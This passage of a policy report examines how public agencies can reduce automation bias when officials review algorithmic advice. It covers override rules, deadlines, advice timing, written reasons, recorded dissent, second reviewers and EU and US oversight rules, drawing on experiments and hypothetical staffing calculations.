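An agency should encourage overrides where its staff regularly see relevant evidence that the tool does not use. It can make this easier by listing the information the score leaves out, such as the current allegation, next to the score. A worker who finds a factual error in the inputs should always be able to overrule the result. Staff should also have more freedom to override the tool when the resulting mistakes are easy to reverse, as the break-even calculation shows.

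Restricting overrides makes more sense where officials see little beyond the tool's inputs, the legal aim is narrow, and the agency has evidence that overrides are making decisions worse. All three were true of the bail court, but a complete ban there would still have lost what the best judges contributed. A milder rule would allow overrides based only on relevant information missing from the tool's inputs, such as a treatment place that has just become available. Judges could not override the tool because of a defendant's race or a recent scandal involving somebody else. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the most relevant facts outside the tool, such as a defendant's financial resources when setting bail, but they did not test whether this works.

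Most agencies probably can't measure officials' performance precisely enough to give more freedom to those with the best record. Differences between the bail judges did persist, with a correlation of 0.64 between their performance in the first and second halves of their cases. But even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to rate individuals, and most agencies have far less data.

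An agency can learn more by pooling overrides across all staff and sorting them by reason. If workers overruled the tool 150 times because a recent investigation had found nothing, the agency can estimate how often they were right to within about 8 percentage points. It should also review a random sample of similar cases in which workers followed the tool, because otherwise it will not know whether overriding was the better choice. If a reason repeatedly proves sound, the agency should consider changing the tool or its cut-off so that the outcome no longer depends on which worker takes the case.

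Haim and Vaithianathan propose that agencies consider investigating every family with a high score unless the team gives reasons not to. The Colorado trial suggests that agencies first check how much harm high-scoring children later suffer when teams see the score and decide not to investigate. When teams worked without the tool, the children with a score of 20 whom they did not investigate later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average, and the proposed rule might have caught some of these cases. When teams could see the score, the figure was only 0.1, so the rule would have added many investigations for little gain.

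An agency can run the same check on the high-scoring families its own staff chose not to investigate. If those families fare much worse than average, it can try the presumption with a randomly chosen half of its teams. It should then measure harm among all reported children, because the extra investigations may take staff away from low-scoring families in danger.

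## Setting deadlines and the moment when advice is shown

Officials improve on a tool's advice when they bring in evidence the tool lacks, and finding that evidence takes time. An official who is short of time checks less. She also considers fewer options, because the tool's answer is already on the screen and she would have to work out any other herself. Disagreeing is also harder to justify when the office is busy, because it takes minutes that she could spend on another case, and accepting the advice takes only one click.

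Suppose a tool is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and a six-minute check catches half of its errors. An official then finds, on average, one error in every 20 checks, or one every two hours. If the tool's error rate falls to 5 percent, finding each error takes four hours. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, it costs more to keep people vigilant as an AI system's errors become rarer. An official with a full queue may skip a check for sensible reasons and still miss an error.

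### Deadlines, caseloads and correction effort

"Time pressure" can refer to three problems. A hard deadline limits the time for one case, as when an officer in Kentucky had to phone a judge within 24 hours of an arrest. A heavy caseload means that each minute spent on one case is taken from the others, even if no single case has a time limit. Correction effort is extra work required only of officials who disagree with the tool, such as getting a supervisor's approval, and it discourages disagreement even when caseloads are light. Hiring more staff relieves a heavy caseload, but disagreeing with the tool still takes more work than agreeing.

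In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of fixing the time per case. They used the task Collins discusses, predicting whether students would pass a class. In their first experiment, 47 online workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and couldn't move on early. For eight of the students, the researchers replaced the AI's correct prediction with a wrong one. Workers rejected these predictions 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. For the other students, they rejected about 10 percent of predictions however long they had, so extra time did not make them reject advice indiscriminately.

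Rejections of wrong advice rose by about 1 percentage point for each extra second, with a margin of error from 0.1 to 1.8 points, so fifteen more seconds could have added anything from 1.5 to 27 points.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), 316 online participants had 20 minutes to prescribe medicines to as many fictional aliens as they could, using rules shown on the screen. Half saw a clock for the whole session and a 60-second countdown for each alien, though they were free to overrun the countdown. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. In the table, "poor advice" means a second-best or wrong recommendation.

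| When the advice appeared | Timers | Followed poor advice | Accuracy | Seconds per alien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | – | 66% | 86 |
| Never | Yes | – | 51% | 44 |
| At once | No | 41% | 77% | 76 |
| At once | Yes | 59% | 74% | 41 |
| After a first judgment | No | 36% | 79% | 79 |
| After a first judgment | Yes | 44% | 76% | 55 |

When advice appeared immediately, people followed poor advice 18 points more often with timers than without. But the advice also helped more with timers, raising accuracy by 23 points rather than 11, because people in a hurry did much worse alone. Some of the extra reliance was therefore reasonable. Part of the increase may also not have come from the advice, since people working fast might have picked the same second-best medicine without it.

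An earlier experiment by the same team found no significant increase in how often people followed poor advice when they were timed. Its 159 participants alternated between blocks with and without timers. When poor advice was shown immediately, they followed it in 56 percent of cases with timers and 51 percent without. People who had worked under the timers stayed fast after the timers were removed, which may have hidden the effect. If officials behave the same way, an agency that relaxes a deadline may not see more careful checking straight away.

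These experiments had fixed sets of answers, so they can't show whether people under time pressure overlook options that nobody has listed for them.

### When correcting the tool takes extra work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of having to correct errors. They asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Everyone marked each figure as correct or incorrect, and a randomly chosen half also had to type in the right number for any they marked incorrect.

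Workers who had to type in the number corrected fewer figures. They missed more of the AI's errors but made fewer needless changes to correct figures. They were slightly more accurate overall, at 68 percent compared with 66, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics and time on the task. The extra work seems to have discouraged both good and bad corrections.

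An agency can't assume its own errors would balance out in this way. The AI got four figures wrong in the seven tables that counted towards the results, a far higher share than most agencies would tolerate. With a more accurate tool, avoiding needless changes would matter more for overall accuracy, so the agency should count missed errors and needless changes separately.

The high error rate also affects the study's finding that workers who were sceptical of AI were more accurate. They caught more errors but also made more needless changes, which would lower their accuracy more if the tool made fewer errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference.

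Beck and colleagues suggest having one group mark errors and another correct them. In a benefits office, a caseworker could flag a doubtful recommendation with one click and pass the case to a colleague with time set aside for it. This makes it easier for the caseworker to disagree, but it won't help if the colleague's queue is so long that flagging a case delays someone's benefits.

More time also does not make up for a lack of knowledge. Workers caught 82 percent of misspelt figures and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31 percent of errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to detect.

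### How much of this involves officials

None of these participants was a public official deciding a real case. There is less evidence from public offices, and it is mixed. In Allegheny County, some call screeners were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with the tool. But workers still overrode miscalculated scores more often than correct ones, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so.

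The child protection staff and bail judges described earlier spent between one and seven minutes on a discussion, hearing or decision. That leaves little time to check the advice, but it doesn't show how much better officials would decide with more time. An agency could test this by giving randomly chosen teams a lighter caseload for a few months and measuring whether they follow wrong advice less often than other teams.

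### Four moments to show the advice

If an agency can't give officials more time, it can still change when they see the advice. The advice can appear at once, on request, after a delay, or after the official has recorded a first judgment. Researchers call the last three options "cognitive forcing" because they are meant to make people think before accepting an answer.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared all three designs with showing advice immediately. As a group, the three designs reduced overreliance on the AI. They helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, who arguably need the help least. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an agency shouldn't choose between designs by asking staff which they prefer.

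In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, recording a judgment before seeing the advice made the most difference under time pressure. With timers running, people who did this followed 44 percent of poor advice, compared with 59 percent among those who saw the advice immediately. They also took 14 seconds longer per alien, about a third more time. Without timers, neither difference was significant. Buçinca and Gajos worked on both experiments, so the second is not an independent replication.

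The 2-point gain in accuracy under time pressure wasn't significant either, but the experiment had little chance of detecting a gain. Forty percent of the advice was poor, and half of that was second-best rather than wrong. Even if everyone who resisted the poor advice had then chosen the best medicine, accuracy would have risen by only about 4.5 points.

A delay gives the official time to think, but she may spend it answering email instead of reading the file. Asking for her judgment before she sees the advice at least produces a record, which lets the agency calculate the weight of advice, a measure of how far she moves from her first judgment toward the advice.

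Advice on request saves time when officials ask for it only in difficult cases, but people don't always ask when it would help, and sometimes ask when it wouldn't. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a three-month study of chess clubs in which students who could ask an AI tutor for help at any time improved by 30 percent. Students who got help only at moments selected by the software improved by 64 percent. The study measured learning rather than the quality of decisions made with help, so it is most relevant to new staff who are still learning to judge cases themselves.

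### The Behavioural Insights Team's experiment

In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation that began inside the British government, compared optional and compulsory chatbot advice in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* In the study, 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States answered questions designed to provoke well-known biases. One group had no chatbot, and a second could consult one if they wished. A third had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering. The fourth also had to send a message, but their chatbot asked questions to make them reflect instead of giving answers.

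In the sunk-cost task, people chose between a hotel room they had already booked for a meeting and a better, free room in a library. In the outcome-bias task, they imagined driving a passenger to an airport by the more reliable of two routes, and half read that the passenger missed the flight. In the anchoring task, they estimated how many babies are born in the United States each day after seeing a random number, either 100 or 50,000. In the decoy task, they chose a magazine subscription, and half saw an extra option that was clearly worse than one of the others.

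| | No chatbot | Optional | Compulsory | Compulsory, reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs: rise in choosing the hotel after paying in full | 29 points | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias: rise in choosing the worse route after a missed flight | 32 points | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Anchoring: rise in the median estimate with the higher number | about 24,000 | about 10,000 | about 2,000 | about 20,000 |
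| Decoy: fall in choosing the cheap subscription | 10 points | 18 | 30 | 17 |
| Attentive participants who finished | 94% | 83% | 70% | 65% |
| Median time for the whole survey | 5 min 59 s | 7 min 20 s | 9 min 49 s | 9 min 48 s |

Compulsory advice significantly reduced sunk-cost bias, outcome bias and anchoring. Optional advice clearly reduced only anchoring, and the reflective chatbot didn't clearly reduce any of the three. The decoy effect grew when people had to consult the ordinary chatbot. In BIT's own tests, the chatbot could identify the decoy as a sales trick and then recommend the option the decoy was meant to promote. Compulsory advice therefore seems to have worked mainly by giving people a good answer, and it made choices worse when the answer was bad.

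Many people gave up on the compulsory versions, which weakens these comparisons. Those who stayed may have been more patient or more comfortable with AI, and BIT calculates that in the worst case some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse. The dropout rate also suggests that officials may not accept compulsory steps. They can't drop out as easily as survey participants, but they can satisfy a compulsory step by typing a few meaningless words.

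BIT's summary describes the compulsory chatbot as advice shown by default, although participants had to write to it first. No group recorded a judgment before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show whether doing so works better. The questions were also invented, and few resembled decisions made in a public office.

The benefits did not carry over when participants later answered similar sunk-cost and decoy questions without a chatbot. BIT found no significant differences between the groups on those questions.

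### How reliance builds up

Showing a direct answer may do more harm over months of use than in a single test. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave users only instructions, only an answer, or both. Spatola's 2026 article on public agencies, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that formats built for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, were associated with greater reliance over time. This reliance made people less able to detect even obvious errors when the system later gave wrong guidance.

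His article gives no figures, so an agency can't use it to predict how many errors its staff would miss. Beck and colleagues' results don't necessarily contradict it. Workers who saw three correct suggestions at the start were no more likely to miss errors afterwards, but three suggestions are a very short history compared with months of daily use.

Spatola's finding is a reason to test staff with wrong advice again after they have used a tool for some time. An agency could also compare a tool that gives the answer with one that first points to the relevant rule. But withholding the answer can remove most of the benefit, as it did with BIT's reflective chatbot.

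### When the first judgment becomes an anchor

An official who works out her own answer before seeing the tool's advice may stick to it even when the tool is right. She has put effort into her answer, and changing it means admitting a mistake, which is harder if a supervisor can see both versions. She then anchors on her first judgment instead of the tool's advice, and under-relies on the tool.

Swaroop and colleagues cite two studies on timing. In the first, by Fogliato and colleagues (2022), experts who had already made an unassisted decision may have paid less attention to the AI's recommendation. In the second, an experiment by Cao and colleagues (2023), giving people less time before their first judgment didn't consistently make them rely more on the AI, but giving them less time to revise that judgment usually made them rely less on the AI.

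Even a small amount of under-reliance can cancel the benefit. In a yes-or-no decision, a first judgment reduces errors only if

share of advice that is wrong × fall in following it > share of advice that is right × fall in following it.

Suppose a tool is right 85 percent of the time, and officials who make their own judgment before seeing its advice follow wrong advice 15 percentage points less often, as in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment under time pressure. That prevents about 2.3 errors per 100 cases (0.15 × 15). If officials also follow correct advice just 3 points less often, they make about 2.6 new errors per 100 cases (0.85 × 3), and decisions get slightly worse overall.

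An agency can try to make it easier for officials to change their first judgment. It can ask them for a provisional view and the fact that would change it, rather than a finished decision. It can also keep first judgments out of staff appraisals and give officials enough time to reconsider. These measures are untested, so the agency should track how often officials reject correct advice before and after it introduces the new step.

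### A staffing example

In a hypothetical office, an official has 400 minutes a day for cases and spends 8 minutes on each, so she decides 50. Recording her own judgment before she sees the AI tool's advice adds 2 minutes per case. The tool is right 60 percent of the time in the 10 cases with unusual files and 95 percent of the time in the other 40. Recording a judgment first makes officials follow wrong advice 15 percentage points less often and correct advice 2 percentage points less often.

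| Cases with a first judgment | Minutes for 50 cases | Cases decided in 400 minutes | Errors avoided per 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 50 | – |
| The 10 doubtful cases | 420 | about 48 | 0.48 |
| All 50 cases | 500 | 40 | 0.02 |

Using the slower procedure for every case reduces the official's output by a fifth and prevents almost no errors overall, because it adds nearly as many errors in the clear cases as it prevents in the doubtful ones. Using it only for the doubtful cases prevents about 2.4 errors in roughly a week's work (250 cases). An office with ten such officials would then need half an extra post to keep up, compared with two and a half if it used the procedure for every case.

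If the office adds the step without adding staff, officials who still have to finish 50 cases will have only 6 minutes per case for everything else. They may then read less of the file or fill in the first judgment as a formality. Allegheny County's screening staff make more than 80 decisions a day, so 2 extra minutes per decision would take more than two and a half hours of staff time each day.

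The benefit of extra time depends on picking out the doubtful cases, and a tool's own confidence is a useful guide to which those are. In Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment, with 479 workers, those who decided without the model got 62 percent of cases right when it was wrong and unsure, but only 30 percent when it was wrong and confident. More time to think would probably have helped less in the confident cases.

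Giving workers more time for low-confidence predictions and less for the rest did not improve their overall accuracy. When a low-confidence prediction was wrong, workers were right 44 percent of the time if the screen also showed that the model's confidence was low, compared with 36 to 38 percent in the other groups that saw predictions. Workers who saw no prediction were right 62 percent of the time on these cases. An agency should therefore tell officials why a case gets more time, and have them record their view before they see the advice.

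The agency should also use the slower procedure when the official has important information that the tool lacks, when the tool's inputs are missing or out of date, or when a mistake would be hard to reverse. For decisions that are hard to reverse, the extra minutes can be worthwhile even if the tool is usually right, because each error prevented matters more.

Officials may treat the quick procedure differently when the agency also uses a slower one. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, participants without timers relied more on poor advice shown at once when only some of the puzzles showed advice that way than when all of them did. The agency should therefore put a small random share of the clear cases through the slower procedure too. If officials' first judgments in those cases are often right where the tool is wrong, the agency has drawn the line between clear and doubtful cases in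 the wrong place.

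## Requiring alternatives, written reasons and recorded dissent

Extra time for a doubtful case helps only if the official uses it to question the tool's answer. To encourage this, an agency can require officials to develop a second option, write down their reasons, record any disagreement or have a colleague check the decision. But officials can complete each of these steps without thinking, and the resulting record then makes the decision look more careful than it was. Few experiments have tested these safeguards, and most of those took place outside public offices.

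### Forced alternatives

An official who must consider an alternative compares two options instead of accepting or rejecting one. If a tool recommends investigating a family, she might have to work out what a voluntary visit from a support worker would involve, write down the strongest evidence for it, and name a fact that would make her choose it. If she listed options with her first judgment, before seeing the tool's answer, she can take the alternative from that list so that the answer doesn't influence it.

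A yes-or-no decision has only one alternative, so requiring officials to consider alternatives means asking them to consider the opposite answer. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) tested this approach on students with firm views on the death penalty, who read research for and against its deterrent effect. Some were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. This reduced bias more than telling students to be as fair as possible. The students were defending their own beliefs and had no automated advice, so the result is more relevant to selective adherence than to automation bias.

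Intelligence agencies use a more elaborate method called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists plausible explanations and rates each piece of evidence against all of them. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 working intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Those who used it skipped some steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent. The study was small and involved no automated tool, but it gives agencies a reason to keep the form short.

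*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a measure similar to requiring alternatives, but the software supplied the opposing argument. When people's trust in the AI was high, showing them an argument against its answer reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 percent and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8 to 20 percent. Showing such arguments every time helped less. In one task, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-arguments than with none, possibly because they stopped reading them closely. An agency can't easily measure an official's trust from case to case, but it can require alternatives only in doubtful cases.

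An agency could also have the tool propose several options. This takes less effort, because the official only has to read the alternatives. But a model that omits a good option from its first proposal may omit it from the rest, and a weak option can make the one beside it look better, as the decoy did in the Behavioural Insights Team's experiment. No study appears to have compared giving public officials several AI proposals with giving them one. An agency that tries this approach should shuffle the order of the proposals and leave a blank space for the official's own option.

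A team can assign someone to argue against the recommendation. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) found that a person who truly held a minority view stimulated better thinking in the group than someone assigned to argue one. Colleagues may find it easy to discount objections from someone who doesn't believe them. A team leader can find real dissent by collecting first judgments privately and asking whoever disagrees with the tool to speak first. If nobody disagrees, the leader can assign a critic as a weaker substitute. A chatbot told to argue the other side is also an assigned critic, and might be just as easy to ignore.

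Busy officials can satisfy a rule that requires alternatives by listing an option nobody would choose, such as "take no action" in every file. A manager can check for this by counting how often staff choose the alternative. If they choose it in none of 300 cases, the true rate is probably below 1 percent, which could mean that the alternatives are weak or that the tool is good. To find out which, the manager can ask a colleague who hasn't seen the recommendations to propose options for 20 of those cases. If the colleague's options are clearly better than the ones on file, the rule has become a formality, and the agency should apply it to fewer cases and allow more time for each.

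### Written reasons

A written reason gives the person affected by a decision something to dispute. It may also make the official check the tool's advice more carefully, but only if she knows before deciding that she may have to explain her decision, because afterwards she can only defend it.

The usual evidence for this safeguard is a flight-simulator experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000). According to *Check the box!* (2023), a paper on AI in recruitment, people who were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. But *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect. This may be because pilots already expect to answer for their decisions. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer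 errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

*Check the box!* reports an experiment in which 93 people, mostly psychology students, used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten job applicants. The dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated a third, and participants could discover this only by opening the applicants' profiles. One group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. They felt more responsible than the control group but did not check more. Another group read that similar systems make errors and that they should check all relevant information, and they checked more than the control group.

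In one experiment in *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 144 students worked on a simulated flight, alone or in pairs, with an automated aid. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right. The aid gave six instructions that contradicted those instruments, and participants followed an average of 3.25 of them. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, and neither did telling participants in training that they must verify. Training that also explained errors of omission and commission reduced the average to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but it did not reduce errors of omission.

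These results suggest that an agency gains more from telling staff which errors to look for than from reminding them that they are responsible. A checkbox marked "I have verified this recommendation" resembles the prompt that failed in Skitka's experiment.

Rewarding accuracy also gives people a stake in the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice, most of it wrong, almost stopped people from suspending judgment. When rewarded for accuracy, participants consulted the AI less, overrode it more and answered more accurately, but they still suspended judgment far less often than people without AI advice. A form for written reasons should therefore include the answer "I can't tell from this file" and specify what happens next, such as a request for a missing document.

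None of these participants was a public official deciding a case. *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, a conference abstract by Busuioc and Alon-Barkat, describes a follow-up to their Dutch experiments in which a randomly chosen group would be made accountable before deciding. The abstract gives no results, so it is not evidence that accountability reduces selective adherence.

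A useful form would require the official to list the evidence she checked outside the tool's inputs and state what it showed. It could also list the tool's most common known errors so that she can rule each one out. These details are harder to invent than a general statement that she considered all the circumstances, but no experiment has compared forms that require such details with forms that accept a general statement.

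Written reasons quickly become formulaic if officials can meet the requirement with a few words, as Kentucky's judges could with "flight risk". Staff can also paste an old reason into a new file or have a chatbot write one. To detect this, a manager can separate five files from their written reasons and ask a colleague to match them up. Guessing would match one in five on average. If the colleague does little better over many sets, the reasons contain almost no information about the cases.

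### When only disagreement needs a reason

Many procedures require officials to give a reason only when they override the system. The police in Spain and the judges in Kentucky worked under such rules, and the EDPS briefing mentions that operators might have to explain an output they reject. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends documenting reasons for agreement as well and checking a sample of agreements, but it presents no test of this advice. The case for treating agreement and disagreement alike rests on reasoning about the burden each places on officials and has no direct experimental support.

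Suppose an official decides 50 cases a day, overrides the tool in five of them and needs three minutes to write a reason.

| Who has to give a reason | Minutes a day | Expected extra time for disagreeing | Reasons collected a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials who override the tool | 15 | 3 minutes | 5 for overrides, none for agreements |
| Everyone, in every case | 150 | None | 5 for overrides, 45 for agreements |
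| Everyone, in a random 10 percent of cases | 15 | None | 0.5 for overrides, 4.5 for agreements |

If officials must give a reason only when they override the AI's advice, an official who is unsure can save three minutes by agreeing. Requiring a reason in every case removes that incentive, but writing 50 reasons a day takes two and a half hours, and an official who writes that many will probably write most of them badly. Requiring reasons in a random sample of cases takes no more time than requiring them only for overrides, and it doesn't favour agreeing or overriding.

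The software should select a case for a written reason after the official has entered her decision but before it takes effect. If she knew in advance which cases would be selected, she could be careful only with those. She also has to know from the start that any case may be selected. If writing the reason changes her mind, she should be able to change the decision, and the software should keep both versions.

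Overrides are a good source of information about what the tool leaves out, but with sampling the agency would get a written reason for only one in ten of them. The agency can recover some of this information by having officials choose a reason from a short list after every decision, whether or not they agree with the tool. Even for decisions outside the sample, the agency must give the person affected any reasons the law requires.

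The opposing argument is that overrides should be harder when most of them are mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice based on several types of data, participants overrode correct advice in 20.8 percent of trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent. If having to give a reason had prevented a third of each kind of override, participants would have avoided about 6.9 errors per 100 trials but lost 3.2 corrections, a net gain of 3.7 correct decisions.

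In the invented office described earlier, officials overruled the tool on new evidence, and 60 of their 100 overrides were right. If the same rule prevented a third of those overrides, it would add about seven errors per 1,000 cases. An agency should therefore find out how often its overrides are right before making it harder to overrule the tool. It can compare the rules by assigning them to teams at random and testing staff with planted errors.

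### Recorded dissent

Overrides show disagreement only from officials who had the power to reject the tool's advice. Documented dissent also covers an official who disagreed with the advice but followed it because her manager told her to, and a colleague who objected to the final decision.

The agency in charge of a tool may never hear of such objections. The EDPS briefing reports that some local managers in Poland's employment offices discouraged or prohibited changes to the software's profiles because they feared scrutiny from above. A separate record of dissent that someone outside the local office could read could have shown which profiles staff disagreed with.

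Dissenters should name the fact or rule they dispute and say what they would have done. Someone with authority over the tool or the decision then has to answer by a fixed date. The decision can usually take effect in the meantime, unless it could cause serious harm that the agency can't reverse.

A written objection achieves little if managers can ignore it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and issued debt notices with little human checking. According to the EDPS briefing, many employees processed the notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had warned in writing in 2014 that the proposed method of averaging income was inconsistent with the law. The scheme went ahead anyway, though the advice later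 helped the commission establish what officials had known.

Dissent is more likely to change a tool if the agency groups objections by subject. In a hypothetical example, benefits staff file 60 dissents in three months, and 24 object that the tool treats one-off holiday pay as regular wages. The agency checks 50 other cases with holiday pay in which staff followed the tool, and finds that the recommendation was wrong in 20. This gives it good grounds to correct the calculation and reopen similar decisions. Without this check, it would know only that staff had objected 24 times. None of the experiments described here measured whether dissent records lead to such changes.

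Officials can misuse dissent by objecting to every risky decision so they are protected if one goes wrong. The requirement to name a fact and an alternative limits this. Staff may also stay silent if managers treat dissent as disloyalty, or stop writing dissents if nobody replies. The agency should publish, at least internally, how many dissents it received, how many it answered on time and what it changed as a result. It should not set a target for the number of dissents.

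### Second reviewers

Public bodies often require a second person to approve an important decision, a rule known as the four-eyes principle. The EDPS briefing describes two versions. In sequential review, the second person sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it. In parallel review, each person decides without knowing the other's answer.

The value of a second reviewer depends on how often she misses the same errors:

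share of wrong advice that both follow = share the first follows × share of those cases in which the second also follows it.

Suppose an AI system makes 100 wrong recommendations and the first official follows 40 of them. If a second official reviews those 40 and makes independent errors at the same rate, she follows 16 and catches 24. But a reviewer who sees a colleague's approval may assume that the work is done. If she then follows 32 of the 40, she catches only eight. These figures are invented. Even reviewers who work separately will share some errors if they read the same incomplete file.

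In Skitka's experiment, 48 pairs of students made errors of omission and commission about as often as 48 students working alone. In each pair, a pilot handled the controls and a co-pilot helped monitor the instruments. The experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about one error in six, so it could have missed a smaller benefit from the second person.

The result doesn't rule out a benefit from separate review. The pairs shared a screen and saw the same automated instructions, and the co-pilot also had to work through 75 multiplication problems. The setup is closer to two busy officials discussing a case in front of the tool than to a reviewer opening the file alone. No experiment appears to have compared sequential and parallel review of AI advice in a public office.

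Parallel review doubles the work, so most agencies can use it only for a random sample and for decisions that are hard to reverse. The second reviewer should not see the first decision, and should see the tool's output only after recording her own view. Someone else must settle disagreements. Sequential review takes less work, but the agency should plant a few wrong approvals among practice files to check that reviewers are reading them. The EDPS briefing describes a version of this method in airport security, where software inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans and screeners learn at once whether they noticed them.

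### Human review in EU law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the organisations that develop a high-risk AI system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

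These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law that took effect on July 27 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, notes that the Act mentions automation bias only among providers' duties, although deployers arguably share the duty to make staff aware of it. The analysis calls Article 14's wording weak and suggests this may reflect uncertainty about what causes the bias and what reduces it. Making staff aware of the bias may also not be enough, since participants in Skitka's experiment who learned about it still followed more than two of the six wrong instructions. Some measures, such as recording a first judgment, may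 reduce over-reliance without making anyone more aware of it.

Article 14 requires a second reviewer for one use, remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police, migration, border and asylum authorities may be exempt. The article does not mention forced alternatives, reasons for agreement or recorded dissent.

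A human's involvement can also take a system out of the high-risk category. One exemption, in Article 6(3)(c), covers systems that look for patterns in past decisions and are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that people may rely too much on a system even if it is only meant to support them. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation creates a similar incentive by restricting decisions based solely on automated processing. An agency can try to avoid that restriction by adding a person who approves everything.

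The EDPS briefing, published in September 2025, addresses this problem but does not claim to interpret the law. It advises organisations to treat a tool as if it acted on its own when operators rely heavily on the tool's recommendations. It also describes a proposal by Johann Laux to design oversight on the assumption that reviewers will sometimes fail. Under this proposal, agencies would have to, among other things, justify using a tool, rotate the people who oversee it, involve several people in decisions, and publish tests of how well the oversight works. The briefing also recommends external audits, but one of its examples is Spain's 95 percent agreement rate, which is uninformative.

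### The dispute over Homeland Security's tools

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets minimum safeguards for American federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The safeguards include an impact assessment, staff training, and a chance for affected people to appeal, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of them.

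In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) argues that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses this definition to avoid the safeguards. In its inventory of AI tools, the department said that several tools presumed to be high-impact were not, because it did not fully rely on their outputs. Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that people can't forget an output they have seen, so it always influences what they do next.

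That argument doesn't fully support her conclusion, because an output can influence a decision without being its principal basis. Dane County's judges, for example, would have made most of the same decisions without the tool's recommendation. If any influence were enough to make an output the principal basis, the word "principal" would be redundant.

Her example of the border surveillance towers is more convincing. The towers use AI to detect people, vehicles and animals, and send alerts to border agents. DHS says the AI "merely alerts" agents to an item it was trained to detect. But agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. Agents who arrive can decide an alert was false, but they can't respond to a person the software missed. DHS could still argue that agents see a person themselves before deciding on any arrest. The dispute then depends on whether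 sending armed agents is itself an action with a significant effect, as Froude believes.

For other tools, an agency could measure and publish how often the output changes officials' decisions. It could withhold the output in a random share of suitable cases, or have officials record a first judgment before they see it. A statement that a human always reviews the output does not provide this information.

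### Green's objection

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) questions whether such rules protect anyone. Green examined 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect. He also argues that the rules make matters worse by giving governments an excuse to adopt faulty tools. The agency and the vendor can blame the official who had the final say, even though she could neither fix nor refuse the system. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarises his view as the claim that oversight policies work as rubber stamps in practice.

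The objection applies to every safeguard in this section. A file with an alternative, a page of reasons and two signatures could lead a court or a minister to believe that a poor tool is under control. Spatola uses the term "procedural theater" for human oversight that exists in the workflow but is too weak to protect anyone. The EDPS briefing warns that organisations may test a tool less thoroughly if they expect staff to catch its mistakes.

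One reply is that human review sometimes works. Allegheny County's call screeners followed miscalculated scores less often than correct ones, and Colorado's child protection teams used information that their tool lacked. Green's evidence that people often fail as overseers does not show that they fail in every office. Also, if human review were no longer required, agencies would still have the tools and might use them to make decisions without it.

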